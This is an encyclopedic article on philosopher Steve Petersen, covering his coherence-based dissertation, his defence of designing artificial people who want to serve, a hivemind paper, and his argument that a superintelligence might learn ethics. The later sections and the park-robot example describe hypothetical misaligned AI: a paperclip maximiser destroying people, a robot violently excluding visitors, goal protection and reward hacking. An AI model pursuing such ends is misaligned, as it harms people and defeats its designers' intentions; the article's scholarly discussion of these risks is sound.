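# Steve Petersen: philosopher of mind and AI ethics at Niagara University

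## Education, career and the route to artificial intelligence

Steve Petersen is a professor of philosophy at Niagara University, in western New York, who works on artificial intelligence, the mind and scientific explanation. He is best known for two arguments about machines that do not yet exist. The first is that it could be permissible to build artificial people (made beings, of any material, with the full moral standing of a human) who want to serve us. The second is that a superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in every area, might become ethical by learning its goals. He has written about such machines since the mid-2000s, and much of this work draws on an account of good thinking that he developed as a graduate student.

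### Degrees and posts

Petersen studied philosophy with mathematics at Harvard from 1988 to 1992 and did his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Michigan from 1996 to 2003, according to his curriculum vitae (Petersen 2018). In between, he taught English in Japanese public schools for three years, as he recalled in the alumni podcast 92 Report's *Steve Petersen, From Improv to Philosophy of AI*. After his doctorate he stayed at Michigan for a year as a visiting assistant professor, then held a Mellon postdoctoral fellowship at Kalamazoo College from 2004 to 2006, where he already taught a course on the philosophy of artificial intelligence.

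Niagara hired Petersen in 2006 for a tenure-track post with little pressure to publish. He told the 92 Report that this had at first felt like a failure by the standards of his Michigan training. He was an associate professor in January 2018 and a full professor by March 2026, when he last updated his curriculum vitae (Petersen 2026). Between those dates, he replaced epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, with philosophy of mind in his list of specialties. He also acts and improvises, and Niagara University mentions performances with Shakespeare in Delaware Park in Buffalo and improvised theatre in Buffalo and Toronto.

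### The dissertation

In his doctoral dissertation, *Belief-Desire Coherence* (2003), Petersen set out to explain what makes one way of thinking better than another. He answered that good thinking serves the thinker's own aims, and that the thinker must be able to measure its success from the inside. Many epistemologists would answer instead that good thinking aims at truth. Eric Lormand chaired the dissertation committee, whose other members were the philosophers James Joyce and Jessica Wilson and the cognitive psychologist Thad Polk.

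He reached this by asking what learning requires. An intelligent creature adapts, and to adapt it must learn. Learning needs feedback on how far the present state falls short of the goal. A creature that is learning to think better has to carry that feedback within itself, where it can only compare its picture of how the world is with its picture of how the world should be. Petersen therefore took the internal standard to be a match between beliefs and desires. He used both words loosely, and counted even a thermostat as a very primitive creature because it performs a function through its own parts.

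This kind of talk assumes functionalism, the view that having a mental state depends on how a system processes inputs into outputs, not on what it is made of. Petersen argued that a robot that copied a nightingale's functional behaviour in every important detail would be just as much a creature as the bird, and that denying this would be biological chauvinism. Functionalism allowed him to write one theory for people and machines. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) was still inclined to think that it also settles questions of consciousness and ethical worth. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, later made him less sure, and he told the 92 Report that he was no longer as convinced that running the right program is enough for moral status, meaning that a thing can itself be wronged.

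The obvious objection to the dissertation's standard is that it allows wishful thinking. If thinking well means matching beliefs to desires, the easiest method is to believe whatever one would like to be true. One could also want whatever one already believes, which Petersen called "thinkful wishing". Both methods would meet the standard perfectly, though they seem to be terrible ways to think.

Petersen replied that a well-functioning creature cannot do these things at will. Its senses give it beliefs it did not choose, and its design (evolution, for humans) gives it desires such as getting food and avoiding pain. Enough of these default thoughts can together override any one of the others, but the creature cannot discard them all at once. He admitted that this reply defends an internal standard by appealing to facts outside the thinker, since wishful thinking would work well in a world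 where wanting something made it happen. He also imagined neurosurgery that would turn people into ideal wishful thinkers, and said they should refuse it because they want the thing itself, not the belief that they have it. That seems right, but it implies that the match between belief and desire matters only as a sign of something else. The same difficulty arose in his later work on machines that could tamper with their own reward signals.

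If neither beliefs nor desires automatically take priority, the thinker has to settle each conflict by looking at related beliefs and desires, which are also open to revision. This is coherence reasoning, which means adjusting a whole set of beliefs and desires for the best overall fit. Petersen later illustrated it with the seating plan for a wedding. The planner gives each pair of guests a positive, negative or neutral score for how well they get on, then looks for the table assignments with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann and Ben score 3, Ben and Carl score 2, and Ann and Carl score −4. Seating all three together yields 1. Moving Carl to another table yields 3, so the best plan separates Ben and Carl even though they get on. Every score affects the total, but no single score decides the plan. Computer scientists call this a weighted constraint satisfaction problem,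 and for a large wedding even a supercomputer cannot in general find the best plan in a reasonable time.

The dissertation has a formal version. Each thought *e* receives a degree of acceptance *a*(*e*), from −1 for complete rejection to 1 for complete acceptance. Each pair of thoughts has a constraint *c*, also between −1 and 1, which is positive where the two support each other and negative where they conflict. The coherence of the whole is the sum over all pairs:

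C = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(eᵢ, eⱼ) · a(eᵢ) · a(eⱼ)

The total rises when the thinker accepts or rejects both of two thoughts that support each other, or accepts only one of two that conflict. Petersen set a fixed positive constraint between the belief that something is so and the desire that it be so, which builds his standard of success into the total. He also tied the default thoughts to a special element that the thinker always accepts, so the thinker starts out favoring them but can still reject them. Learning means changing the constraints that are free to vary so that the thinker can reach a higher total than before.

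His running example was a robot built to keep a public park clean. Its designers give it fixed aims, including picking up trash and keeping itself in working order. These two aims conflict when a piece of garbage lies out over a cliff. The robot has no higher aim to settle the conflict, so it has to weigh them along with everything else it believes and wants. Petersen added that the robot might conclude that the surest way to keep the park clean is to keep all visitors out, by violence if necessary, because its designers forgot to include visitors in its notion of a park. This aside from 2003 is a compact statement of the alignment problem, that of making a capable AI pursue ends compatible with human interests, which later became the subject of much of his research.

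The formal treatment of coherence came largely from the philosopher Paul Thagard. With Elijah Millgram, who works on practical reasoning, Thagard had built a computational model of deliberation called DECO. Its elements are goals, sub-goals and actions. Positive links join elements that help bring one another about, and negative links join elements that are hard to combine. The set of elements the model accepts is the agent's plan. DECO covers deliberation about ends as well as means. A goal with too many conflicts can drop out, and a person who wants to run every day can come to adopt the goal of running a marathon.

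Petersen thought DECO was incomplete because it could not learn. It takes as given which actions further which goals, but anyone seriously deliberating has to find this out and revise it as beliefs change. The most tightly connected plan might also bring the agent less of what it wanted than a looser one. He proposed running DECO inside his own system, which would strengthen or weaken DECO's links depending on whether they led to better matches between belief and desire. He proposed the same for ECHO, Thagard's model of how scientists weigh competing explanations, in which settings such as the importance of simplicity were somewhat arbitrary.

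It is hard to judge from the dissertation how much of this would work in practice. Petersen called his procedure an algorithm schema, since the details would vary with the creature, and conceded that the step linking thoughts by their content was "very hand-wavy". Coherence problems of this type are NP-hard, which makes a fast exact method very unlikely, so he relied on artificial neural networks to approximate the answer. His illustration had 18 nodes. In a footnote to *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016), he wrote that he now leaned toward an alternative to Thagard's way of measuring fit. He cited Peter Grünwald, whose method is to choose the theory that gives the shortest description of the data, an idea close to Petersen's later work on patterns.

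### Computational epistemology and the early papers

Petersen called this kind of work computational epistemology. Formal epistemology uses mathematics, above all probability theory, to say what makes beliefs better or worse. Computational epistemology also requires that a computer could easily carry out the recommended method. Petersen told the 92 Report that his real interest in the background was the philosophy of AI, but that "you couldn't really say that in those days". This may reflect the job market more than his own reluctance to mention the subject, since the first sentence of his dissertation gives the wish to build intelligent machines as a reason for studying intelligence. In 2004 he also published a paper on creatures, learning and emotion with the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

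The papers that followed were mostly about knowledge and philosophical method. In *Analysis, Schmanalysis* (2008), Petersen argued that philosophers who analyse a concept such as knowledge or justice are forming intentions about how to use the word. They use reasons to choose the best theory to attach to it, so the result is more than an empty definition or a report of local usage.

In *Utilitarian epistemology*, printed in *Synthese* in 2013, Petersen (2011) compared true belief to money, since both are good only for what they contribute to welfare. On this analogy, knowledge is like money earned and a lucky true belief is like money found. Because a dollar earned buys no more than a dollar found, he denied that knowledge is worth more than true belief. He explained the intuition that it is worth more as a useful rule of thumb that people mistake for a fact about value.

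Naturalism runs through all of this work. Petersen (2014), in *A Normative Yet Coherent Naturalism*, defined it as the view that science is the only route to knowledge. Critics had asked what scientific method could establish that view, and naturalists had tended to retreat to the milder position that they prefer science. Petersen instead defended the stronger view. He took science to be inference to the best explanation, and explanation to be the unification of many facts under few. On those definitions, philosophy and mathematics can count as science, and naturalism could be a scientific conclusion about knowledge. This requires a very broad notion of science, which includes the careful discovery of everyday facts. Petersen did not expect to convince committed opponents, and claimed only that naturalists can hold their view without contradicting themselves.

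### From robot ethics to alignment research

Petersen began presenting "The ethics of robot servitude", a paper on whether people may design artificial persons who want to serve, in 2006 and published it in 2007. It changed the direction of his work, though he half regretted it at the time. He described it to the 92 Report as "sort of like a blot on my resume", because colleagues could not see why a philosopher would spend time on AI. But few others had published on the subject, and journals and editors began asking him to review early papers on the dangers of superintelligence. He thought he had a good answer to the best-known version of this worry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, but while writing it up he found that Bostrom had foreseen his objections. In 2020 Petersen said that he "went into the literature skeptical, and came out scared".

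Since 2021 outside funders have bought him time for technical work on alignment, usually by paying for a reduction in his teaching. Petersen lists five grants, without amounts:

| Period | Funder | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Survival and Flourishing | an extra semester of sabbatical |
| 2022–2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | reduced teaching |
| 2023–2024 | Nonlinear / Center for AI Safety | reduced teaching |
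| Fall 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | reduced teaching |
| 2025–2027 | Open Philanthropy | reduced teaching |

Petersen connects this money with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving by evidence and that counts AI among the largest threats to human survival. The funding seems not to have shaped his alarm about AI, since he had already said in print that he was scared a year before the first grant. The grants do seem to have changed which researchers he associates with. He spoke at ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley, in 2024 and 2025, and at Agent Foundations 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of the four referees on his current CV, Abram Demski and John Wentworth, are independent alignment researchers.

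## Artificial people designed to want to serve

When Petersen began writing about intelligent robot servants, the few authors who had discussed them agreed that using them would be a new form of slavery. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) argued that using them could be permissible. Petersen had not expected this conclusion, which came out of his research on the nature of intelligence.

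### What Petersen defended

Petersen defined engineered robot servitude as making non-human persons who are designed to want the jobs that people find "unpleasant or inconvenient", and giving them that work. He granted that these robots would be people, that moral worth does not depend on what someone is made of, and that enslaving a person is wrong. He therefore could not answer critics by saying that the servants are only machines.

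The thesis does not cover three similar cases. Some robots could pursue many ends and choose to help humans, as some humans choose to help whales. They are volunteers, so their service needs no defence. Petersen condemned forcing robots to work against their will, which is slavery, and changing an existing person's desires to make them want to serve. In the cases he defended, the robot wants to serve from the start, so its designers do not override an earlier will.

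Petersen begins his positive case with retrievers. Breeders shaped them to enjoy fetching, and nobody wrongs a retriever by letting it fetch. A much more intelligent retriever that still loved fetching would fetch more resourcefully, and he saw no reason why letting it fetch would then become wrong. This argument relies on his view that intelligence is adaptability in pursuit of goals, whatever the goals are. Designers could build an intelligent robot that found the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as humans find sex. That taste seems as arbitrary as the human taste for dried leaves in hot water, an example he borrowed from the comic novelist Douglas Adams.

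Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, denied that dogs support Petersen's conclusion. Labradors have many desires unrelated to human wishes, and they often want to keep fetching after their owners have had enough. Dogs also lack the kind of agency that makes autonomy so important for people. Petersen had imagined the intelligent retriever to remove this difference in agency, but Bales thought it safer to reason from humans, an intelligent species we already know.

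### The human-engineering objection

Petersen knew of only one persistent objection to engineering robots that want to serve, which is that if this is allowed, engineering humans who want to serve should be allowed too. Such humans would be like the delta caste in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose upbringing makes them welcome menial work, and most readers find that repugnant. The objection requires that engineering such humans is wrong and that the robot case is relevantly similar. Petersen argued that none of the main ethical theories supports both claims.

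For a follower of Kant, much depends on whether the servant has autonomy, the capacity to govern itself by reason. If a laundry robot has autonomy, letting it do laundry respects one of its own ends. It also serves other people's ends, but so does a shopkeeper, and Kant forbids only treating a person as a mere means. If the robot lacks autonomy, giving it laundry wrongs it no more than loading a washing machine wrongs the machine. The same reasoning applies to the engineered human, so on this reading Kant's theory does not explain why that case is wrong. Kant also held that cruelty to dogs hardens people toward one another. Petersen replied that letting a creature do what it enjoys is not cruel, and that a robot shaped like a laundry bin would hardly teach its users to expect service from humans.

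Aristotle's ethics explains the human case better. If humans have a particular way of living well, engineers who give them other aims lead them away from their own good. But robots have no nature apart from their design, so a laundry robot would live well by doing laundry, and the analogy with humans fails. An Aristotelian could say instead that a virtuous person would not design such servants. Petersen thought this explained nothing unless someone could say why the act is vicious. Bartek Chomanski later argued that creating servile beings would exhibit the vice of manipulativeness, as Schwitzgebel (2025) summarised the objection in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. The wrong would then lie in the designer's attitude, even if the robot lived well. To answer Petersen, the objection also has to explain how a designer can manipulate someone who does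 not yet exist.

### Adding a "fool satisfied"

John Stuart Mill held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because the pleasures of the mind are worth more than those of the body. Petersen, who describes himself as a utilitarian, thought this view came closest to capturing what troubles people about engineered servants. A person who wants only to do laundry seems to be a satisfied fool. The objection doesn't apply to every kind of service, since designers could also make robots that want to prove theorems or look after children.

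Petersen's reply about the launderer depends on who would otherwise have existed. Turning a future philosopher into a launderer would wrong that person. But a robot designed from scratch to love philosophy would be a different individual from the launderer, so making the launderer deprives nobody of a better life. Often, if the launderer weren't made, no one would be made instead.

This moves the argument into population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Petersen drew on the work of Derek Parfit, who set out many of the field's puzzles. If someone must create one of two possible people, it is at least permissible to choose the one with the better life. If the choice is whether to add a person, Petersen found it hard to say that a contented launderer makes the world worse. If the launderer did, so would every dolphin born, because dolphins are capable only of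 lower pleasures than the launderer's.

He admitted that this step is the most controversial premise in an argument for what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people each have a welfare of 100. The first step adds 10 people at 10, whose lives are worth living and who harm no one. The second brings everyone to 60, which raises the total from 1,100 to 1,200 and removes the inequality. Each step seems acceptable, but there are now twice as many people, all much worse off than the original 10 were, and repeating the steps lowers welfare further. Petersen offered no solution, and remarked that what stumps Parfit generally stumps him.

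Some philosophers block the argument by denying that anyone gains or loses by coming into existence. On this view, engineering a human servant could be wrong only because of its effect on people who would exist anyway, such as disappointed parents. Petersen thought this view did little to support the objection, because robots have no parents and neither would humans grown in vats.

Bales argued against a related assumption, that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table may do wrong even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also cited the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Schwitzgebel imagined parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at nine. These cases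 show that a life can be worth living and still be wrong to create. They do not settle whether it is wrong to create robot servants, because the parents in both cases go on to do something terrible to an existing child, and Petersen did not defend anything like that. Bales therefore added that creators wrong a person by creating them without a central good of a flourishing life, and counted autonomy among those goods. If that is right, the case against the laundry robot depends on whether it lacks autonomy.

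### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen returned to the subject in *Designing People to Serve*, a 2011 book chapter that he has also cited as 2012. In it he imagined a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. The machine can use metal and plastic or human-like DNA, so it can produce both robots and beings much like humans. Petersen called both kinds artificial people and asked which buttons it is permissible to press.

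Petersen began with an imagined button that combines the DNA of two willing partners and grows an ordinary baby in an artificial uterus. This differs little from existing fertility treatment. If it is permissible, so is making a robot with similar dispositions, unless the material matters. The next buttons make people who are indifferent to tobacco or who love mathematics, followed by a person whose greatest pleasure is making others happy. The last buttons make people who delight in clean laundry, safe driving or well-run sewers. A button that makes an artificial scientist who longs to cure cancer arguably already makes a servant, so anyone who accepts it needs a reason to refuse the later ones.

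The chapter's main new argument is that a person's freedom cannot depend on whether evolution or a designer supplied their desires. Natural selection might someday produce humans with a strong inborn love of art or of helping others, and it would be odd to call them less free than people are now. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecular duplicate of one of them today, and Petersen concluded that the duplicate would be just as free. Similarly, if having a designer disqualified someone from being a person, humans would not be people if God had created them.

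He also questioned whether the launderer's life would be a lesser one. Mill's test for a higher pleasure is which of two pleasures people prefer once they have experienced both, and an artificial person who knew Shakespeare might still prefer laundry. Even if a sculptor's life is better, one could press both the sculptor button and the laundry button. He argued that anyone who objects to adding less than ideal lives should also want animals to stop breeding, and humans too once the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than humans are.

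John Danaher, a philosopher who later wrote a paper with Petersen, reconstructed the argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In his version, it is not wrong, other things being equal, for people to have their deepest desires satisfied. An artificial person could have serving as its deepest desire, and its makers could give it the opportunity to serve, so it is not wrong to create one. Danaher found this "somewhat appealing" but was not ready to endorse it. The first premise covers only the satisfaction of desires that someone already has, so Petersen's arguments about duplicates and population ethics have to show that giving someone those desires is not wrong either.

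### Whether the servant's life would go well

In *Is it good for them too?*, a chapter published in 2017, Petersen (2016) tested the claim on a harder example, robots designed for sex. He assumed the robots would be people and asked only whether such a life would be bad for them. Making them could still be wrong because of its effects on their partners or on society.

If well-being consists of pleasure, the robots could do very well. What a creature enjoys depends on its makeup, so a designer could make them take intense pleasure in encounters that would bore a human. A designer could also harm a robot, for instance by making it feel pain whenever it went too long without sex.

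Pleasure may not be enough for well-being, since a heroin addict with a steady supply can have plenty of it and still want a different life. A second account defines well-being as the satisfaction of desires. Petersen replied that the addict's problem is conflicting desires, which a well-designed robot need not have. Many human longings, such as the wish to rise in status, are probably left over from primate evolution, and a robot would not inherit them.

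The third account lists goods that make a life better whether or not anyone wants them. If intellectual activity is on the list, a life of sex alone would be poor even for a robot that wanted nothing else. Petersen replied that the robot could be designed to write erotic poetry, study anatomy and psychology, and bring all its intelligence to its work. That reply is weaker for other kinds of service, because it is harder to see how laundry could occupy a person's whole mind. The third account therefore leaves his position more open to criticism than the other two do.

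Petersen also considered whether it matters that the robot's life could have been better. Mark Walker, an early critic of robot servitude, had compared choosing between a servile life and no life to choosing between one punch in the face and two, since in each case one should first look for a better option. Petersen thought the comparison unfair, because Walker was granting that the servile life is worth living. He compared it instead to being kissed once when one might have been kissed twice. He then said that he saw no inherent wrong in designing a person for sexual service, "whether human or robot", a conclusion his 2007 opponents had thought absurd. In 2007 he had sympathised with the intuition that the human case is wrong, and argued only that no good explanation of that intuition would also condemn the robot case.

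### Autonomy and self-respect

In the 2016 chapter, Petersen quoted Frederick Douglass's newspaper on the myth of the happy slave and took seriously the idea that slavery wrongs even a contented person by taking away their autonomy. Walker had raised this objection about an imagined robot nanny that wants only to look after two particular children, arguing that its makers had chosen its life plan for it. Petersen replied that the robot would be free to do what it wanted, and that it could also reflect on its desires and resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger.

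Maciej Musiał objected to the act of design itself. Danaher (2019), in *The ethics of designing people*, traced this argument to Jürgen Habermas's criticism of eugenics. Habermas argued that designing a person compromises their autonomy and equality and makes them a product. Bales thought this argument went too far, and doubted that humans would lose their autonomy if they learned that a god had designed them.

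Bales conceded a good deal to Petersen and gave a narrower argument, about servants who are joyful, free to leave and willing from the start. Bales assumed that autonomy depends on a person's history and relationships as well as on present psychology, so even two molecular duplicates could differ in autonomy. In a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing academic, so that she becomes psychologically just like the industrious Ann, yet only Ann seems autonomous. But the dean overrode desires Beth already had, whereas a newly created person has no earlier desires to override. Bales therefore also needed to show that creation alone can impair autonomy, and argued that it does when the new person cannot in practice shed the desires they were given or when the creator treats the person as a tool.

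Bales's other main argument is that a servant whose desires derive from someone else's has no independent aims. A robot that vacuums only because a human wants a clean room is much like a wife who defers to her husband in everything. This is persuasive about a robot whose basic desire is to obey, but, as Bales acknowledged, it does not apply directly to one that simply loves laundry. Bales also assumed servants with no desires unrelated to their service, while Petersen's launderer might spend its free time on Shakespeare or Mahler. The two were therefore partly discussing different robots, but Bales's is the more likely product because manufacturers would probably find obedience more useful than a fixed passion for laundry.

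Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, proposed that any AI deserving the same moral consideration as a human should have self-respect. Schwitzgebel illustrated this with Klara, a robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly give her life to make modest improvements to the life of the girl she serves. He argued that Klara fails to see that she matters as much as the girl does, and that this is bad in itself even though it makes nobody unhappy. He contrasted her with a custodian at his university who likes his work, reads in the evenings and would leave if conditions became bad. A robot could choose such a life and still respect itself, but its users could not count on it to put their interests first.

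This objection points to an omission in Petersen's 2007 discussion of Kant's ethics, which considered how others treat the servant but not people's duties to themselves. Kantians include self-respect among those duties. A duty of self-respect would give Petersen the kind of explanation he said he could not find, because it would show why engineering servile humans is wrong and would apply equally to robots.

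Petersen could answer that his laundry robot respects itself and is free to quit. But he also wrote that effective designers would make quitting about as hard for the robot as giving up food or sex is for humans. Schwitzgebel holds that a person should have a real tendency to question the values it came with and to rebel against oppression, even violently if the treatment is bad enough. Schwitzgebel also conceded that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI servants, and that he would have to disagree with them. Since Petersen is a utilitarian, the two may disagree less about robots than about whether self-respect has value apart from welfare.

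### Petersen's own limits

Petersen put limits on designing such people from the beginning. He held that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of. People might pay to have a robot made, as they pay an obstetrician, but they would not own it. If a robot designed to love doing laundry reasoned its way out of that desire, forcing it to continue would be slavery. Its makers would also owe it something if the laundry ran out, and Petersen suggested that they should then give it unnecessarily dirty clothes. He ruled out designing people who want to kill, who will predictably be miserable, or who crave tasks that are dangerous to them.

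In 2007 Petersen thought that slavery required forcing someone to work against their will. By 2016 he thought that a robot could be happy and still be a slave, and that legal ownership was enough to make it one. He also suggested that a robot might owe the debt for its own manufacture, provided it had reasonable opportunities to repay and could declare bankruptcy. This is the least comfortable part of his proposal, since he acknowledged that indentured servitude can shade into ownership.

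Petersen wrote that he sometimes could not shake the feeling that there was something "ethically fishy" about this conclusion, and did not know whether the feeling was irrational or the beginning of a better objection. He gave it little weight because such reactions have so often been wrong about people who seem different. Bales replied that instinctive sympathy has also helped drive moral progress. In 2007 Petersen warned that people who could build such robots would have strong incentives to rationalise their use, and he asked for a wide margin of error. If the dispute persists, he argued, it is better to miss out on many happy robots than to risk creating "a new race of slaves".

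### The hivemind paper

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) argued that it could be desirable for people to merge their minds, another prospect that science fiction usually presents as a nightmare. In a broad sense, a hivemind is any group whose members together form a further agent of some moral significance, as couples and companies may already do. In a narrow sense, the members dissolve into the group and no longer count separately. Danaher and Petersen treated the difference as one of degree. A group can share beliefs, desires and plans, which they called rational unity, or experiences, which they called phenomenological unity.

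Danaher and Petersen first argued only for keeping an open mind, because moral views on matters such as slavery and the rights of women have changed so much that modern individualism could be mistaken too. They then argued that merging could bring greater intimacy, better problem-solving, more impartial concern for others and new ways for life to have meaning. The appeal to intimacy is doubtful for the narrow kind of hivemind, since intimacy seems to require two people. Danaher and Petersen replied that people who seek intimacy are trying to remove the barriers between them, and that this aim doesn't imply a stopping point.

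They also answered the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argued that each human body needs a single agent to decide what it will do. They suggested that technology might remove that need. They responded to the objection that communist regimes had already sacrificed individuals to the group by arguing that those regimes relied on coercion and never aimed at a shared mind.

For the same reason, they insisted that joining a hivemind be consensual and that members who keep some individuality be free to leave. Someone who dissolves completely cannot leave, but they compared this to choosing euthanasia, not to slavery, because no unfree individual remains afterwards. They advised people to try moderate forms of merging before anything irreversible. The designers of a willing servant cannot ask for its consent beforehand, because it does not exist yet.

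## Whether a superintelligence would learn to be ethical

Petersen's robot servants want what their designers intended them to want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the designers of a far more capable machine could easily fail to give it the goals they intended. An AI that could design smarter versions of itself might soon exceed human ability as far as humans exceed mice. Evolution would not have shaped it, so nobody should expect it to share human concerns. Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose final goal (a goal sought for its own sake) is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including people, without malice.

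Petersen replied in *Superintelligence as superethical*, which he finished in 2016 and published in 2017. He described himself as playing devil's advocate and built the reply almost entirely from claims Bostrom already accepted. He argued that designers could not write a complex final goal into a machine, so the machine would have to learn it. Learning a goal means reasoning about it, and he thought such reasoning would lead the machine to ethics.

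### Goals too complex to program

The instruction to maximise paperclips does not specify what counts as a paperclip. The machine would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips that would snap on first use. The most important case is a clip that can never hold paper because the paper and the people who might have used it have been turned into paperclips too. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous. Petersen thought programmers could settle some, but not all, of these questions in advance. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it would not help, because someone would still have to specify how the copies should resemble it.

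Human values are also too complex to program, so Bostrom proposed value learning, in which the machine learns its final goals. Learning an instrumental goal, one pursued only as a means to another, is straightforward. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. It learned to protect its queen because games went better when it did. But it evaluates the queen by how much the piece helps it win, so it will still sacrifice the queen to win the game.

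A final goal seems to have no such standard. If the machine revises its paperclip goal for a reason, it must have judged that goal against something else, which was its real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. Petersen called this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's thesis that beliefs cannot change what a person wants unless the person already has some further desire.

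Yet people do seem to learn final goals. Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer above money, and readers think he is better for it. Petersen thought it was not much help to say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and merely found a better means to it, because happiness is too vague a goal. He turned to specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague goal more definite. If that is right, there is no sharp line between finding the means to a vague goal and finding out what the goal is. The standard for doing this well is coherence, the overall fit among beliefs and desires that he had studied in his dissertation.

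In 2017 Petersen held that coherence could guide such reasoning but was too formal to be a goal itself. In 2020 he was willing to call it the agent's one fixed, unlearnable goal. That concedes something to Hume, though Petersen added that an agent can pursue coherence only if it has other desires to fit together.

Petersen argued that Bostrom's preferred design for value learning, AI-VL, already reasons in roughly this way. It considers many candidate utility functions, each of which gives every possible world a score. The machine estimates how likely each candidate is to be the right one and acts on the weighted average:

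Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) · P(Uᵢ is the right function | w)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate counts all paperclips and another counts only useful ones. A world made entirely of paperclips scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second. A world where people still use a modest supply of clips scores 60 on both. If the machine thinks the candidates are equally likely, the worlds average 50 and 60, so it leaves people alone. If it becomes 70% confident in the first candidate, the averages are 70 and 60, so it chooses the world of paperclips. What the machine pursues therefore depends on its beliefs about which candidate is right. Petersen admitted that the calculation is far too large for any real computer, and that nobody knows how to write the standard that makes one candidate right.

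### From future selves to everyone's goals

The next steps explain why coherence might push a machine toward ethics, starting with an agent's concern for its own future. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures normally, except for those on any future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit concluded that some final goals are irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at finding means to his ends, and that a superintelligence needs only this kind of rationality.

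Petersen answered with a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense has the same indifference, and she schedules surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the appointment, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. She seems to change her final goals twice a week. But Bostrom himself held that almost any capable agent would protect its final goals from change, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. By that standard Hortense is bad at pursuing her ends. Street was defending the indifference, and she described another creature who could have it coherently because he is naturally calm about pain every Tuesday. Petersen agreed that this creature is coherent, because it consistently avoids distress and never works against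 itself.

It is often unclear what counts as a program's future self. A program could copy itself, swap memories with other programs or rewrite its personality. Bostrom suggested sorting such programs into "teleological threads", each united by its values, instead of into individuals. Petersen inferred that a machine would see no real difference between a later version of itself that carried out its goals and a separate descendant that did so. A standard objection to basing ethics on prudence is that people benefit from the sacrifices they make for their future selves, but not from those they make for others. Petersen thought this objection would lose its force for minds that can split, because there may be no fact about which later copy made the sacrifice.

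Petersen added that the same argument applies to a machine's designers as well as its successors. A machine that directs its successors toward its goals must see that its designers directed it toward theirs, so learning what they wanted is at least highly relevant to learning its own goal. A machine built to make paperclips could guess why people want them, and would settle on making useful ones. Even if its designer were a mad scientist who wanted revenge on a former boss at an office supply store, other people's goals would have shaped the scientist too, and the machine would find no sharp line between their goals and the scientist's. It would end up seeking the most coherent set of goals across all creatures, which Petersen thought plausibly just is ethical reasoning. He compared the result to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine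 should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

### Where the argument could fail

Coherence alone does not seem to make an agent good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard challenged Korsgaard's argument that it does by imagining a Caligula who wants to maximise suffering and pursues this aim with complete consistency. Petersen accepted that the case seems possible, and relied instead on the machine's belief that the lines between agents are blurred. That belief may not be enough. Caligula could agree that no deep fact separates him from his victims and still want everyone to suffer, including himself. The argument applies to him only if he is still working out what he wants, because only then would other people's goals bear on his own.

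The backward step has the least support. An agent protects its goals into the future because this gets it more of what it wants now. A paperclip maximiser gains nothing similar by honouring its designers' intentions once it exists. Petersen relied on the symmetry of the thread, but one agent can create another without the two sharing aims. In the 2020 chapter, he himself observed that nature made sex pleasurable to reward reproduction, and that humans have found ways to get the reward without reproducing. This example is awkward for his argument, because learning this history gives nobody a reason to have more children. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection has no intentions, but people also often know what their parents hoped for and want something else.

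In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that knowing what is right differs from caring about it. Dung granted that a superintelligence might reason superbly about morality and even write good ethics papers. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on its conclusions. It would also have no motive to change the goal, since that would probably lead to fewer paperclips, a point for which Dung cited Petersen's 2020 chapter. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Dung answered that this affects only how people should describe the machine. If it called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would deny that it had made a genuine moral judgment, but it would still have killed people.

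Dung did not discuss the 2017 argument. Petersen could reply that Dung's machine already has a definite goal, while his own is still finding out what its goal is and can treat its designers' intentions as evidence. The dispute then depends on whether a real machine would still be finding out its goal. Dung pointed to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward signal. Game-playing systems have often found ways to collect reward without playing as intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely. In such cases the reward signal, not the designers' intention, determined what the system pursued. Dung left open whether this holds for other kinds of training, or for a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

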